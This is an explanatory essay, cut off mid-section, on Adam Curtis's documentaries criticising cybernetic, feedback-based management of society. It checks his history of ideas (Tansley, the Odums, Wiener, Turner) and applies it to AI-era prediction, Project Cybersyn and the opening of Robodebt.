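# Adam Curtis's critique of cybernetic governance and its bearing on debates about AI

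## What is Curtis's argument against managing society as a machine?

Adam Curtis (born 1955) is an English documentary maker who has worked for the BBC since the early 1980s. He builds his films largely from BBC archive footage, sets them to pop music and, until 2022, narrated them himself. Most of them trace who thought of an idea, which powerful people took it up, and what went wrong. In the mid-twentieth century, engineers and scientists learned to describe machines as networks that keep themselves stable. Curtis argues in several films that other people mistook this for a description of nature, markets and human society. He holds that politics has suffered as a result, because people who see society as a system to keep steady stop asking what else it might become.

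Curtis made the argument most fully in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a series of three one-hour films that BBC Two broadcast in May and June 2011. Today's AI systems did not exist then, and he has said little about them since, so anyone who applies the argument to them is extending it.

### Cybernetics and the thermostat

Curtis objects to ideas from cybernetics, the study, begun in the 1940s, of how machines, animals and organisations steer themselves by feedback. In feedback, the results of what a system does return to it as input and alter what it does next. A household thermostat, the usual example, measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on when it falls below the setting on the dial and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, and the room returns to its equilibrium, the state a system goes back to after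 a disturbance, without anyone attending to it.

A thermostat can hold a temperature, but someone has to choose it. If one person in the house feels cold and another pays the bill, improving the thermostat will not settle what the temperature should be. This example is not Curtis's, but it illustrates a good part of his complaint.

Cybernetics also popularised a more ambitious idea, the self-organising system, in which order arises from the parts acting on one another with no one in command. Curtis's 2011 series takes its title from a poem about such a world, published in 1967 by the American writer Richard Brautigan. As Design Observer's *A Dream World Made by Machines* (2011) describes it, deer wander past computers in "cybernetic forests", mammals and machines live in "mutually programming harmony", and people, released from work, go back to nature while the machines look after them. Curtis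 uses the title with some irony, because his films are about the owners, programmers and officials whom the poem leaves out.

### The argument in five steps

Curtis told Darke in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a September 2011 interview, that he tells a story and argues for an interpretation of it at the beginning and the end. He does not lay out premises, so the argument below is reconstructed from his opening and closing narrations and his interviews.

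1. Engineers model a machine as a network that stabilises itself through feedback. Curtis has no quarrel with that. In The Register's *Adam Curtis* (2011), an interview from the day of the first broadcast, he called it "fine as an engineering concept".

2. Other people project the model onto things that are not machines. The first film is about markets: Alan Greenspan, by then head of the US central bank, persuades the newly elected Bill Clinton in 1992 to cut spending and let markets, with computer networks supplying instant feedback, do the work of reform. The second is about nature. There Curtis (2011), in *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*, tells how the British botanist Arthur Tansley took from Freud a picture of the brain as electrical circuits, applied it to plants and animals, and named the result the ecosystem (whether Curtis has Tansley right is a separate matter). The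 third film is about genes, and about the biologists who described living things as machines for carrying them.

3. People come to see themselves as components. The first film closes on "helpless components" in a global system. The second shows young Americans of the counterculture, the wing that left politics for communes, living as equal nodes in a network and using feedback to keep their small societies steady. By the end of the third, a human being is hardware running genetic software.

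4. Power drops out of view, though it has not gone anywhere. Curtis told The Register that he distrusted all the talk of connection because he "hadn't noticed power had disappeared". In the communes the rules forbade formal power structures, so aggressive members bullied weaker ones, who could not band together in their own defence, and most of the communes broke up within a few years. In the first film, markets that supposedly run themselves collapse across East Asia in 1997. The US Treasury Secretary, Robert Rubin, then presses rescue loans on the stricken countries, foreign investors use the moment to get their money out, and local taxpayers keep the debt. In the third, Western reporters put the Rwandan genocide down to ancient hatreds, where Curtis points to a racial myth that Belgian colonial rulers had exploited.

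5. Politics shrinks to keeping things stable. The second film has the plainest case. Jay Forrester, an American systems engineer, builds a computer model of the whole world, forecasts a collapse, and recommends zero growth to hold everything in equilibrium. Environmentalists object that he has left out the possibility that people might change their values, and has thereby protected the existing hierarchy. The closing narrations, which Popova (2012), in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, transcribes, carry the same point into the other two films. People know that market stability has failed and cannot picture an alternative, and they accept a "fatalistic philosophy" of themselves as machines because it excuses their failure to change the world.

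Curtis argues that managing society as a machine leads to managerialism, his critical term for treating politics as the job of keeping an existing order running.

Curtis's complaint is about politics, but he discusses nature because people trust biology. In *In Conversation with Adam Curtis, Part II* (Obrist, 2012), an interview with the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist, he says that an idea which looks biological seems more real than other ideas and therefore true. So an idea from engineering goes into ecology or genetics and comes back to politics as a fact of nature, which makes it hard to vote against. This is why the second film spends so long on ecologists who found that animal populations swing wildly and never settle. His argument doesn't depend on that finding, because even if every forest on earth did return to balance after a fire, it wouldn't follow that a country should.

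The third film fits the scheme only loosely, because it has little to do with feedback or balance. Its theme is code, from which people conclude that they cannot help what they do. The link to the other two films is that people use the idea as a reason for not trying. That is a claim about motives, which is hard to prove from the lives of two or three scientists and a history of the Congo. Curtis has said that he was "terribly proud" of this film and also that it was "really bonkers".

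### Protesters as managers

Curtis directed his strongest criticism of managerialism at people who thought they were fighting the existing order. He had written against them in the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, in 2011, and he repeated the argument to Obrist that winter, while protesters were camping outside St Paul's Cathedral in London. The protesters believed that if people met without leaders and responded to one another, a new kind of order would emerge. Curtis called this a "static managerial theory", in which feedback among individuals produces stability and nothing more. To annoy the protesters, he added that it was also Adam Smith's invisible hand, the doctrine that private dealings add up to public order, and therefore what they had come to protest against.

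Curtis returned to this argument in *Dancing and cibernetics*, a 2018 interview for the Reina Sofía museum in Madrid. He had sat in on some meetings of Occupy, the protest movement that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He thought social media had brought people together superbly, but they then didn't know what to do next, so they held meetings. In his view, they had confused an engineering process with a picture of the future. He contrasts them with the utopian socialists of the 1830s, such as Charles Fourier, who wanted his new society to employ "fairies" to look after the heartbroken. Curtis considers this idea mad, but prefers it to a discussion of procedure.

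Occupy had a good slogan, wide sympathy and no programme, and it failed, as Curtis says. But this is limited evidence that a movement needs a programme, because movements with programmes fail too. In 2011 Curtis contrasted Occupy with the Muslim Brotherhood, which he thought was getting ahead in Egypt because it had a vision. The Brotherhood won the presidency in 2012, and the army removed it from power a year later.

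Curtis also doesn't resolve whether a movement can have leaders without becoming a dictatorship. He says that beating entrenched power requires someone to inspire millions of people, including people whose views that person finds horrible, and that this takes some sort of hierarchy. Believers in networks reply that hierarchies end in dictatorship. Curtis says he is not sure that is true, and cites the failure of Occupy as evidence. Occupy's failure is evidence that leaderless movements are weak, but it has no bearing on whether movements with leaders become dictatorial, which was the worry that led people to favor networks.

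### The planners before them

In *Pandora's Box* (1992), a six-part series, Curtis criticised what looks like the opposite of the creed he attacked in the 2011 series, because the people in it had a centre, a plan and somebody in charge. The series is about technocracy, rule by experts or technical procedures in place of political choice. Its subjects include the Soviet economic plan, the American officials who worked out mathematically which Vietnamese villages to bomb, and the economists who told governments that they could manage a society scientifically.

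Curtis told Obrist that after the war, a generation of experts believed scientific reasoning could settle every social and political question. By the 1970s, it had plainly failed to do so. In his account, two groups that should have disagreed about everything drew the same lesson from this failure. Conservatives concluded that nobody can plan anything and that order will emerge from the free market. Hippies concluded that rationality itself was the problem, and in the 1990s a surprising number of them joined the conservatives, especially in Silicon Valley. (The films call this mix the "Californian Ideology.") Politicians no longer had a better world to offer, so they turned to managing the existing one. Curtis thinks both groups rejected too much. "I think rationality's all you've got to work with," he says, as long as people know its limits.

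Curtis attacks both central planning by experts and leaderless networks, and he thinks they overlook the same thing. Both offer a method, calculation for planners and feedback for network enthusiasts, that is supposed to deliver the right order without anyone having to win an argument about what that order is or confront the people who benefit from the present one. He says of both, in nearly the same words, that they cannot cope with the dynamic forces of politics and history.

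Soviet planners differed from the network believers in wanting to change the world, sometimes in monstrous ways. Curtis half admires them for it, speaks of their "grand political project", and wants politics to recover that ambition. His complaint that people settle for stability applies to the network believers and the cautious politicians of the 1990s, but it does not apply to Soviet planners. Someone who uses Curtis to object to a scheme for running society by computer therefore has to decide whether they are objecting to a machine that would enforce a five-year plan or to one that would keep everything as it is.

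### Targets, predictions and an empty screen

*The Trap* (2007) falls between the two series in both date and subject. It is about a simplified picture of human beings as selfish, almost robotic creatures, and the performance targets with which governments then tried to steer public services. A target is a form of feedback in which someone picks a number, staff report against it, and managers correct the shortfall. In the interview with Darke, Curtis gives a political reason for targets: leaders who have accepted the system and have no story to tell about where the country is going use their power to enforce targets where they make no sense. He says the results are absurd and voters turn away.

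Curtis blamed much of this on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Prospect's *Adam Curtis's paranoia* argued that he had misunderstood it. Game theorists study how people allow for one another's likely responses, and most of their recent work had been about cooperation. The article also called it odd to blame academics for a shift in trust and compassion, since they do not have that sort of power. Both criticisms are fair, but they weaken Curtis's account of where the targets came from more than his objection to the targets.

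After 2011 Curtis turned his attention to systems that predict. His blog post "Now Then" (2014) moves from politicians who dig up their opponents' old statements to computer systems that record the present, compare it with the past, and look for patterns. In a Hacker News discussion of the post (ddeck, 2014), one reader quoted the claim that the aim of all this is to find "ways of stopping change" and called it a false conclusion, arguing that people who dig up an old quotation want to embarrass somebody. Another pointed out that a recommendation system need not keep repeating the past, because its designers can have it try things the customer is less likely to pick and learn from the result. The engineering point is correct, and it weakens any claim that prediction must stop people from changing.

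*HyperNormalisation* (2016) gives a larger example, Aladdin, which the summary in International Times describes as a computer system that manages about 7% of the world's financial assets by analysing the past to anticipate what may happen next. According to the same summary, Curtis sets Aladdin beside a view he attributes to the German theorist Ulrich Beck, that the world has become too complex to change and politicians should only foresee and avoid risks. Scarth's *Adam Curtis' Spooky Carnival* quotes the film's opening complaint that no one has any vision of "a different or better kind of future".

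These later examples change the argument slightly. Somebody chose the thermostat's target, but a system that learns from records derives its target from what people did before, so it is harder to find anyone who chose it. In the 2018 interview, Curtis says that such machines make people live with "the ghost of your own past". They can work out what a person wanted yesterday and supply more of it. The Hacker News reader's point about trying new things does not fully answer this objection, because a system that experiments still needs someone to decide what counts as a good result.

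Curtis's best-known remark on the subject is weaker than it sounds. In *Hypernormalisation*, a 2016 interview with The Register, he said that the internet is "fundamentally an engineering system based on feedback" and that engineers want to keep things stable. They do want the network to be stable, but that doesn't mean the society using it will be, any more than a reliable telephone exchange prevents a revolution. Curtis partly grants this in the same remark, when he says that the internet is brilliant for organising people and got them as far as Tahrir Square in Cairo. His other point, that it could not tell them what to do once they were there, is more convincing.

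Curtis finds some kinds of modern power hard to film. In *Adam Curtis* (2025), a Spectator Australia interview about his series *Shifty*, he said they make him cry, sometimes literally, because he cannot find pictures for them. Computers, he said, "govern our lives, but nothing happens". He finds personnel departments and finance as bad, just people in glass offices pressing keys, and he cannot face another shot of a server farm. In 2011 he said he had always wanted to make a film about managerialism but thought it impossible, because with managers nothing really happens. By itself, this complaint shows only that power can be dull to look at, but it gives a concrete sense to the claim that power drops out of view. Decisions that leave nothing to film are hard to report, and people seldom organise against something they have never seen.

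### The change of mind in 2021

Curtis does not regard all this as a doctrine. When his series *Can't Get You Out of My Head* came out in 2021, Niemi, in a piece of the same title, suggested to him that the series contradicted his earlier work, such as the idea that computers and the internet had taken over people's lives. Curtis agreed. He said the fear that social media manipulate people had become "overblown hysteria", "which is different than what I've said before". He described himself as a journalist who changes his responses as he finds things out, and said there "isn't any consistency" in what he does.

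In 2011 the BBC's listing for *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* promised films about humans "colonised by the machines they have built". In 2016 Curtis himself said that Facebook surrounds its users with people like themselves and leaves them weaker and more fragile. But he has withdrawn the claim that algorithms control minds, so readers can no longer cite him in support of it.

Most of Curtis's argument never depended on what was retracted. He claims that engineers model machines as self-stabilising networks and that others apply the model to nature and society. These are claims about the history of ideas, so the retraction doesn't affect them. Nor does it affect his claims that power then goes unnoticed and that politics becomes maintenance. In 2021 he was still telling The Quietus' *What Does The Future Hold?* that society was in a "state of stasis", and his line about computers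 that govern lives came four years after the retraction.

After his retraction, Curtis can no longer claim that machines have turned people into components, but he can still claim that people see themselves that way. The retraction even supports this second claim. He told Niemi that his natural audience's explanation of Donald Trump had as much to do with the audience as with reality. People who attribute an election result to manipulation by machines have a reason not to ask what they did themselves. Curtis had said much the same at the end of the third film in 2011 about people who attribute their conduct to their genes.

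## Does the history of cybernetics and the counterculture bear him out?

Curtis's claims about the history of ideas are easier to check than claims about what algorithms do to people's minds. He is weakest on the idea of the ecosystem, which he attributes to one man and one moment, and strongest on the route from the communes to Silicon Valley, where he could draw on a professional historian.

### Tansley's ecosystem

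In the second film of the 2011 series, Curtis traces the idea of the ecosystem directly to Freud. In his account, soon after the First World War, Arthur Tansley has a dream in which he shoots his wife with a rifle in an African village. He reads Freud to understand the dream, and in 1922 he travels to Vienna to be analysed by him. Curtis says Tansley then applied Freud's electrical model of the brain to nature, as "vast interconnected circuits" through which energy flows between animals and plants. Peder Anker, a Norwegian historian of science, says on camera that Tansley transferred the model "one to one, almost". Curtis adds that Tansley expected a disturbed ecosystem always to tend to return to its original balance.

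Curtis's account of Tansley's life is largely sound. Anker (2002), in *The Context of Ecosystem Theory*, reports that Tansley astonished his botanist friends by calling Freud the most important thinker since Jesus. Tansley also wrote a bestselling book on psychology and worked nearly full time in the field for some years. It is harder to establish whether any of this gave him the idea of the ecosystem.

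Tansley (1935) introduced the word "ecosystem" in *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms*, during a dispute with the South African ecologist John Phillips, who held that the plants and animals of a region make up a "complex organism". Tansley thought this was bad science and proposed a system in the physicist's sense, made up of the organisms together with their soil and climate. He credited the idea of a system to Hyman Levy, who had argued that scientists work by mentally isolating a piece of the world for study, and he admitted that the isolation is partly artificial. He mentioned "constant interchange" among the parts and, once, "webs of life", but he described no circuits or flow of energy.

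Curtis's account of balance is better supported, although he added the "always" himself. Tansley writes of a universal tendency towards dynamic equilibrium and thinks mature vegetation comes closest to it. But he also says that the equilibrium is "never quite perfect", that ecosystems are "extremely vulnerable", and that all vegetation may be constantly changing.

Tansley also suspected that Phillips was seeing in nature the ideal human society he hoped for. Curtis makes very nearly the same complaint 76 years later, in a film that casts Tansley as the culprit and takes its title from the paper in which Tansley made it. POSIWID's *The Ecosystem Myth* (2011), a blog post from the day after the broadcast, picked up on this. Curtis had written that the communes turned to "Arthur Tansley's idea of the ecosystem", and the blogger asked how anyone could fairly call it Tansley's idea when he had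 opposed designing societies on ecological lines. The blogger overcorrects, though, in saying that Tansley attacked the idea of a self-regulating system, because Tansley kept the concept of equilibrium when he attacked that of the organism.

*Arthur G. Tansley's 'New Psychology' and its relation to ecology* (Dagg, 2007) compares Tansley's psychology with his ecology. As Curtis describes, Tansley drew the mind as a combustion chamber with pipes, and as a web of ideas through which psychic energy moves. But Dagg found neither the network nor the energy in Tansley's formulation of the ecosystem. Animal ecologists worked out food webs in the 1920s, and Raymond Lindeman combined energy with the ecosystem in 1942. The word "ecosystem" came from a colleague of Tansley's, A. Roy Clapham. Dagg thinks the mental network was probably Tansley's own addition to psychology, where it did not catch on, so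 Tansley may have brought the idea to psychology as an ecologist rather than taken it from there.

Dagg argues against Anker that an idea everybody shared cannot explain why one man did something different. Machines, organisms and energies seeking equilibrium had been common ideas in popular science since the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, so finding them in both Tansley's psychology and his botany does not show that he brought them from one to the other. Dagg does give psychology a role, but almost the opposite of the one in the film. Psychologists had to study the mind separately from the body while knowing that it was part of a larger whole. In Dagg's view, this taught Tansley to mark out a unit for study and leave speculation out of it.

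Anker has partly accepted this view. Beneath his blog post about the film, *My Interview in Adam Curtis' BBC TV Documentary* (2011), a reader asked for a letter or other proof of the projection. Anker referred him to the first chapter of his book *Imperial Ecology*, but the reader replied that he knew the book and had not found the proof there. In December 2011 Anker agreed that Tansley's ecosystem was "rather empty" compared with later versions, and that the brothers Howard and Eugene Odum, among others, had filled it in. He still held that Tansley drew analogies between human behaviour and ecological change, and he may be right. But if the concept was empty, Tansley cannot have moved a network of energy into it "one to one".

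The Odums fit Curtis's argument much better than Tansley, whose paper came out more than a decade before cybernetics had a name. In the University of Reading's *Chaos and order in ecology*, James Hill describes how Howard Odum redrew ecosystems as electrical circuits with feedback loops in the 1950s and built some of the circuits, while Eugene spread the idea through his textbook. Hill follows the film so closely, down to its opening caption, that his account is hardly independent evidence. Still, the BBC's synopsis, which Anker's post reproduces, also dates the projection of cybernetic ideas onto nature to the 1950s. If Curtis had started there, he would have had his case, because scientists who had learned cybernetics did describe nature as a self-regulating machine.

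According to Hill, ecologists have kept the Odums' idea of energy flows but dropped their idea of balance. Daniel Botkin studied moose and wolves on islands in the Great Lakes and found that their numbers kept changing. George Van Dyne tried to model an entire Colorado grassland, and sent students to follow individual animals and record every time they ate. His computer model produced no stable pattern. But political ideas also appeared in the ecology that replaced balance. Hill quotes Paul Colinvaux, who explained the growth of plant communities as the sum of many "bits of private enterprise". If ecologists can find a free market in unbalanced nature, then taking political lessons from biology is risky even without a belief in balance.

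### Feedback without balance

Curtis tends to treat feedback and stability as the same thing. The ecologist Robert May showed how far apart they can be. May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, reviewed equations that give next year's figure from this year's. The best known of them, which ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023) credits him with popularising, fits on one line:

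x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

Here x is a population as a fraction of some maximum, and r is its growth rate. The term (1 − x) is the feedback, because it slows growth more as the habitat gets more crowded.

With r at 2.8, a population that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.7, drops to 0.588, rises to 0.678, and continues in smaller and smaller swings until it settles near 0.643, roughly as a thermostat behaves. With r at 3.2, the same population goes to 0.8, then 0.512, and then keeps alternating between about 0.799 and 0.513. With r at 3.9, the population is chaotic and never settles or repeats. Two populations that start at 0.300 and 0.301, a difference too small for a field biologist to detect, are at about 0.58 and 0.36 after eleven generations.

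The feedback has the same form in all three cases. It arrives a generation late, though, and as r rises it overcorrects. The equation has a balance point at 1 − 1/r, and each generation multiplies a small departure from that point by 2 − r. When r is 2.8, the multiplier is −0.8 and the population overshoots the balance point by a little less each time, but at 3.2 the multiplier is −1.2 and the overshoots grow. In the continuous version of the equation, where growth responds to crowding at once, the population always settles.

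Engineers knew about this problem well before May. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, discussed it in *Cybernetics* (1948), where he compared an overcorrecting machine to a patient whose hand swings past the pencil he is trying to pick up. So Curtis is wrong to suggest that systems thinking implies balance.

Curtis's political complaint still holds after the correction. At r = 3.9 the population is unpredictable, but nothing it does will change r or the equation. People who pictured their society this way would expect booms and crashes, but would still have no idea that they could decide to live differently.

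Wiener did not share the belief that Curtis finds among the people who borrowed from cybernetics. In *Cybernetics* he denied that free competition stabilizes itself, and he thought modern societies had remarkably little self-regulation of any kind. He also doubted his friends' hope that his methods would cure social ills, because social scientists have only short runs of data and affect what they observe.

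Wiener went further in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), answering a French friar, Father Dubarle, who had imagined a machine for governing. Wiener feared that a few people would use such a machine to control everyone else, or that politicians would adopt techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had thought of them. The second fear is close to what Curtis calls managerialism. Wiener was not much afraid that the machine would take power by itself. He also warned against letting a machine make a decision without first examining how it will decide, and recalled the story of the monkey's paw, a charm that grants a couple's wish for £200 as compensation for their son's death.

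Other cyberneticians were bolder, such as Stafford Beer, who worked on Project Cybersyn for Chile's socialist government. Curtis can fairly say that he is criticising what people did with cybernetics. But the field produced its own critics early, which viewers of his films would not guess.

### From the communes to Silicon Valley

Curtis had a good guide to the counterculture in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), by Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford. Turner's Stanford staff profile lists the 2011 series among the documentaries his research informed, and he appears briefly in the second film.

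Turner divides the young rebels of the 1960s into two groups. The New Left organised and marched to change laws and governments. The people he calls New Communalists thought politics was the problem and tried instead to change their own minds, with the help of small tools, in communities of friends. Stewart Brand, a Stanford biology graduate, became their supplier. As Turner told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure in an interview, Brand and his wife went from commune to commune asking what people needed, and the resulting *Whole Earth Catalog* sold a million copies. Brand kept his contacts after the communes failed. In 1985 he helped found the WELL, an early online community, and people from his circle went on to shape *Wired*. In the 1990s the magazine described the internet much as they had once described the commune, as small groups of equals with no need of government.

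Turner also explains simply how power returned to the communes. The members abolished rules and rulers, but they still had to make decisions and cook. Without an agreed procedure, people with charm, confidence or the title to the land made the decisions, and women did the cooking, as they had in the suburbs. Members could not appeal against their leaders, because officially there were none. This account agrees with the bullying that Curtis describes, but it requires no theory of ecosystems. A group that had never heard of feedback would have had the same trouble if it had abolished its rules, so the collapse of the communes is poor evidence against the machine model in particular.

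Curtis and Turner differ about where the story starts. Some reviewers praised Turner for showing that hippies gave the world computing, and Technoccult's *How Silicon Valley's Hippie Roots Led to Its Modern Elitism* quotes his reply: "Nothing could be further from the truth." He argues that computing and the counterculture both came from the military-funded laboratories of the Second World War and the Cold War, where scientists worked across disciplines with little regard for rank. Curtis describes how a metaphor spread from engineering into society, while Turner traces people and money, which are better documented.

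Turner's later book, *The Democratic Surround* (2013), takes the story back to the 1940s, when American social scientists and artists wanted media without a single commanding voice because they blamed mass broadcasting for the rise of fascism. So the distrust of hierarchy that Curtis calls "the dream of the machines" also had a respectable political source. Turner discusses how American pro-democratic propaganda was connected with the counterculture and the computer in an interview with Alexandre (2015), *Des médias de masse à la révolution numérique*.

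Turner's conclusions have also moved away from Curtis's. Indexical's *Machine Politics* (2019) announced a lecture by Turner on how a dream of expressive individuals with their own technology became the foundation of a new authoritarianism. Two years later, Curtis was still describing a society in stasis.

Curtis took the phrase "Californian Ideology" from a 1995 essay of that name by the London media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. They argued that California's hippies and entrepreneurs had come to agree that new technology would free individuals from the state. The left-wing version of this belief promised an electronic meeting place where anyone could speak, and the right-wing version promised an electronic marketplace. Well-paid technical workers could believe in both at once.

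The two authors thought this was bad history. The American government had paid for much of early computing, defence contracts had funded Silicon Valley, and public money had built the internet. Even Charles Babbage had a British government grant for his calculating engine in the nineteenth century. They also asked who suffered for this freedom, and pointed to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty and owned slaves. They proposed instead a mixed economy in which the state, private companies and amateurs would build the new media together. Their example was Minitel, the French online service, which the state telephone company spread by giving away terminals. Their point about public money still holds, although the Minitel example has aged badly because France switched the service off in 2012.

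Curtis keeps the alliance of hippies and entrepreneurs but treats Ayn Rand, the Russian-born American novelist who preached self-interest, as the main influence. According to Design Observer, the first film's material on her includes a 1959 television interview, members of her circle, and Silicon Valley figures who named companies and children after her. One link is solid, because Alan Greenspan did belong to that circle. Naming children after Rand shows admiration, but not that anyone learned from her to trust computer networks. In Scarth's summary of the film, a self-correcting algorithm could look equivalent to a self-correcting market. This is a resemblance between two ideas, but Curtis's argument depends on a causal link.

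Curtis says little about public money, which is strange because it would have helped him show how power drops out of view. A government had paid for the network whose enthusiasts believed they had escaped government. He also mocks Occupy for lacking a programme but doesn't mention that one of his own sources had proposed one, the mixed economy.

### Origins and influence

Even if Curtis is right about where every idea came from, an idea's origin does not refute it. The Odums' ideas of energy flow and the balance of nature came from the same circuit diagrams, and ecologists learned which to keep by studying lakes and grassland.

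Critics have also objected to the connections Curtis draws between events. The White Review's *On Adam Curtis' Can't Get You Out of My Head* argued that an earlier film implicitly blamed two artists, both vocal critics of Donald Trump, for his rise because they were making art in bankrupt New York while he was buying property there. Glazzard's *Adam Curtis's Bitter Lake* (2015) suggested that Curtis's film about Afghanistan might be worth more as storytelling than as history.

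King (2026), in *Living in Hypernormalised Times*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of *HyperNormalisation*, explains why such joins persuade people. Previously unseen footage seems authentic, and viewers extend their trust in it to Curtis's "much more debatable interpretations". King adds that a style built on unmasking is "vulnerable to its own critique". Curtis accuses rulers of replacing the real world with a simple story, but he tells a simple story himself. Scarth reports that J. Hoberman had said much the same about *The Power of Nightmares*. King is writing about the 2016 film, but the Tansley episode could be his best example. Curtis presents a dream and a leap, but the real history involved an academic quarrel, a borrowed word, and several ecologists adding parts over twenty years.

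The best defense of Curtis is that he traces an idea's influence, not its truth. POV Magazine's *Anticipating a Reckoning* describes ideas as the protagonists of his films and "the motors of history". False ideas influence people too, and a historian can trace who adopted one and what they did with it without refuting it. Curtis has also been open about the kind of work he wants to do. BFI's *Culture is a smokescreen* (2021) quotes his call for journalism that makes "an imaginative leap" to connect scattered scandals.

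This answers the complaint about origins for only part of the film, because the opening caption also promises to show that the ecosystem "wasn't even true". A claim about influence also needs evidence that one person read another, worked with them or took their money. Curtis has no such evidence connecting Tansley with the communes. It does exist for Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* recommended Wiener's *Cybernetics* to people setting up communes. Readers who reached the book's chapter on society would have found Wiener denying that free markets stabilize themselves.

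## Could AI manage a society, and should it?

Curtis tends to conflate whether planning and feedback can manage a society with whether they should. He says they cannot cope with the forces of politics and history, which is a claim about their ability, but he also says they offer no picture of a better future, which is a reason not to want them even if they work. Even if a machine could run a welfare system or an economy, people might still have good reasons to refuse it. Governments can also give work to a machine that does it badly, and one of the best-documented cases, in Australia, did not involve AI.

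### Three responses to twelve disturbances

Cybernetics sets a limit on what a regulator can do. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called it the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different states a thing can be in. Under the law, a regulator with few responses cannot keep a system steady if many different things can upset it.

Take a welfare office that meets 12 distinct kinds of trouble and has 3 responses: it can pay, refuse, or refer the case elsewhere. Ashby assumes that the same response to two different troubles produces two different outcomes. Any single outcome can therefore turn up at most once for each response, so no more than 3 of the 12 troubles can end in it. Covering all 12 takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. An office that always chooses perfectly can narrow twelve possible results to four, and it would need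 twelve responses to bring every case to the same result. The usual formula puts this in logarithms, where division becomes subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In bits, that is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, and two bits distinguish four outcomes.

Much depends on Ashby's assumption. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a buffer can absorb disturbances without any response, as savings carry a family through a week without pay. It adds that a bacterium copes with complicated surroundings just by varying how much it moves. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology", and Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, considers applying it to institutions and nations more art than science.

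The arithmetic is still a useful check on claims about AI. A computer may be able to distinguish thousands of kinds of claimant, but it can respond in only three ways if the statute allows only three. To get more from a cleverer regulator, a government has to give it more powers or more money, which is a political decision. But the law doesn't support the view that society is too complex for machines in particular, because human officials face the same limit. The law also applies only once someone has decided which outcomes are acceptable.

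### Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who built on Ashby's law, had a chance to apply it to a national economy. The socialist Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and began nationalising industry faster than his officials could manage it. In 1971 one of them, Fernando Flores, asked Beer for help. The result was Project Cybersyn, which the historian Eden Medina describes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* as an early computer network for regulating the nationalised factories and managing the change from capitalism to socialism.

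Beer's team planned a telex network to carry figures from the factories to Santiago, a computer program to check them for signs of trouble, an economic simulator for trying out policies, and an operations room. The New Statesman describes the room as hexagonal, with screens on the walls and seven white fibreglass chairs with built-in buttons. Beer tried to satisfy Ashby's law by having most problems solved where they arose. A warning was to go first to the factory concerned, and to the level above only if the factory had not fixed the problem within a set time. Officials in Santiago would therefore not need a response to everything that could go wrong on every factory floor.

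Much of Cybersyn never worked as designed. According to the blog history *Project Cybersyn*, the telex network was never linked to the computer program, so staff copied the figures across by hand, and the simulator was never complete enough to make serious estimates.

The telex machines did prove useful in October 1972, when some 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against the government and threatened the food supply. Officials used the network to coordinate the trucks they still controlled. Medina told WNYC Studios' *Cybernetics for the People* that this was one of the system's most valuable results. A set of reading notes on her history, also titled *Project Cybersyn*, adds that the coordination seems to have used neither the computer program nor the operations room, and that telegrams would have worked as well. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military officers into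 his cabinet. In September 1973 the armed forces overthrew him, and the project ended.

Cybersyn was unfinished and lasted less than two years, so it is a poor test of whether machines can run an economy. It is better evidence on whether cybernetics means passive stability, as Curtis tends to assume. Its makers used feedback to keep factories producing while the government changed who owned them and what they were for. Curtis could reply that the government's goals came from an election, not from Beer's diagrams. That is true, but it means that cybernetics can serve people who want to change a society as well as people who want to keep it stable.

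### Predicting a life

Beer's program looked for trouble in factories. Governments now also use computers to predict what will happen to individual people, and the Fragile Families Challenge tested how well this works. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the challenge, which used data on 4,242 American families whom researchers had followed since the birth of a child around 2000. The organizers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from birth to age 9. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training.

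On the organisers' scale, a perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the most elaborate entries.

The teams worked in 2017, with the methods of the time and a sample that was small for machine learning. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, got better results from short essays that British 11-year-olds had written in 1969. Language models used the essays to predict the children's test scores about as well as their teachers' assessments did. Combining the essays with those assessments and genetic data explained about 38% of the variation in how far the children later went in education. Most of the variation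 was still unexplained, though, and schooling is probably easier to predict than an eviction. *The Book of Life Approach* (Verhagen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that turned Dutch population records into more than 100 million written life histories that a language model can process, but it reports no forecasts.

Better models will not remove all of the error. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out what the predictions had missed. Some important events had happened after the last survey, and the surveys had not asked about some other important factors. More data would help fill the gaps in the surveys, but predictions would still miss the effects of later events that the data could not include.

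A government can still manage a population. A finance ministry can budget for unemployment without knowing who will lose a job, just as an insurer can price policies without knowing which driver will crash. Problems arise when an official applies a figure that is true of a whole group, or of a whole year, to one person in one fortnight.

### Robodebt

Australia did this on a large scale between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme compared benefit records with tax records to find people the government had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave income over a longer period, often a whole year, so the system spread that income evenly across the fortnights.

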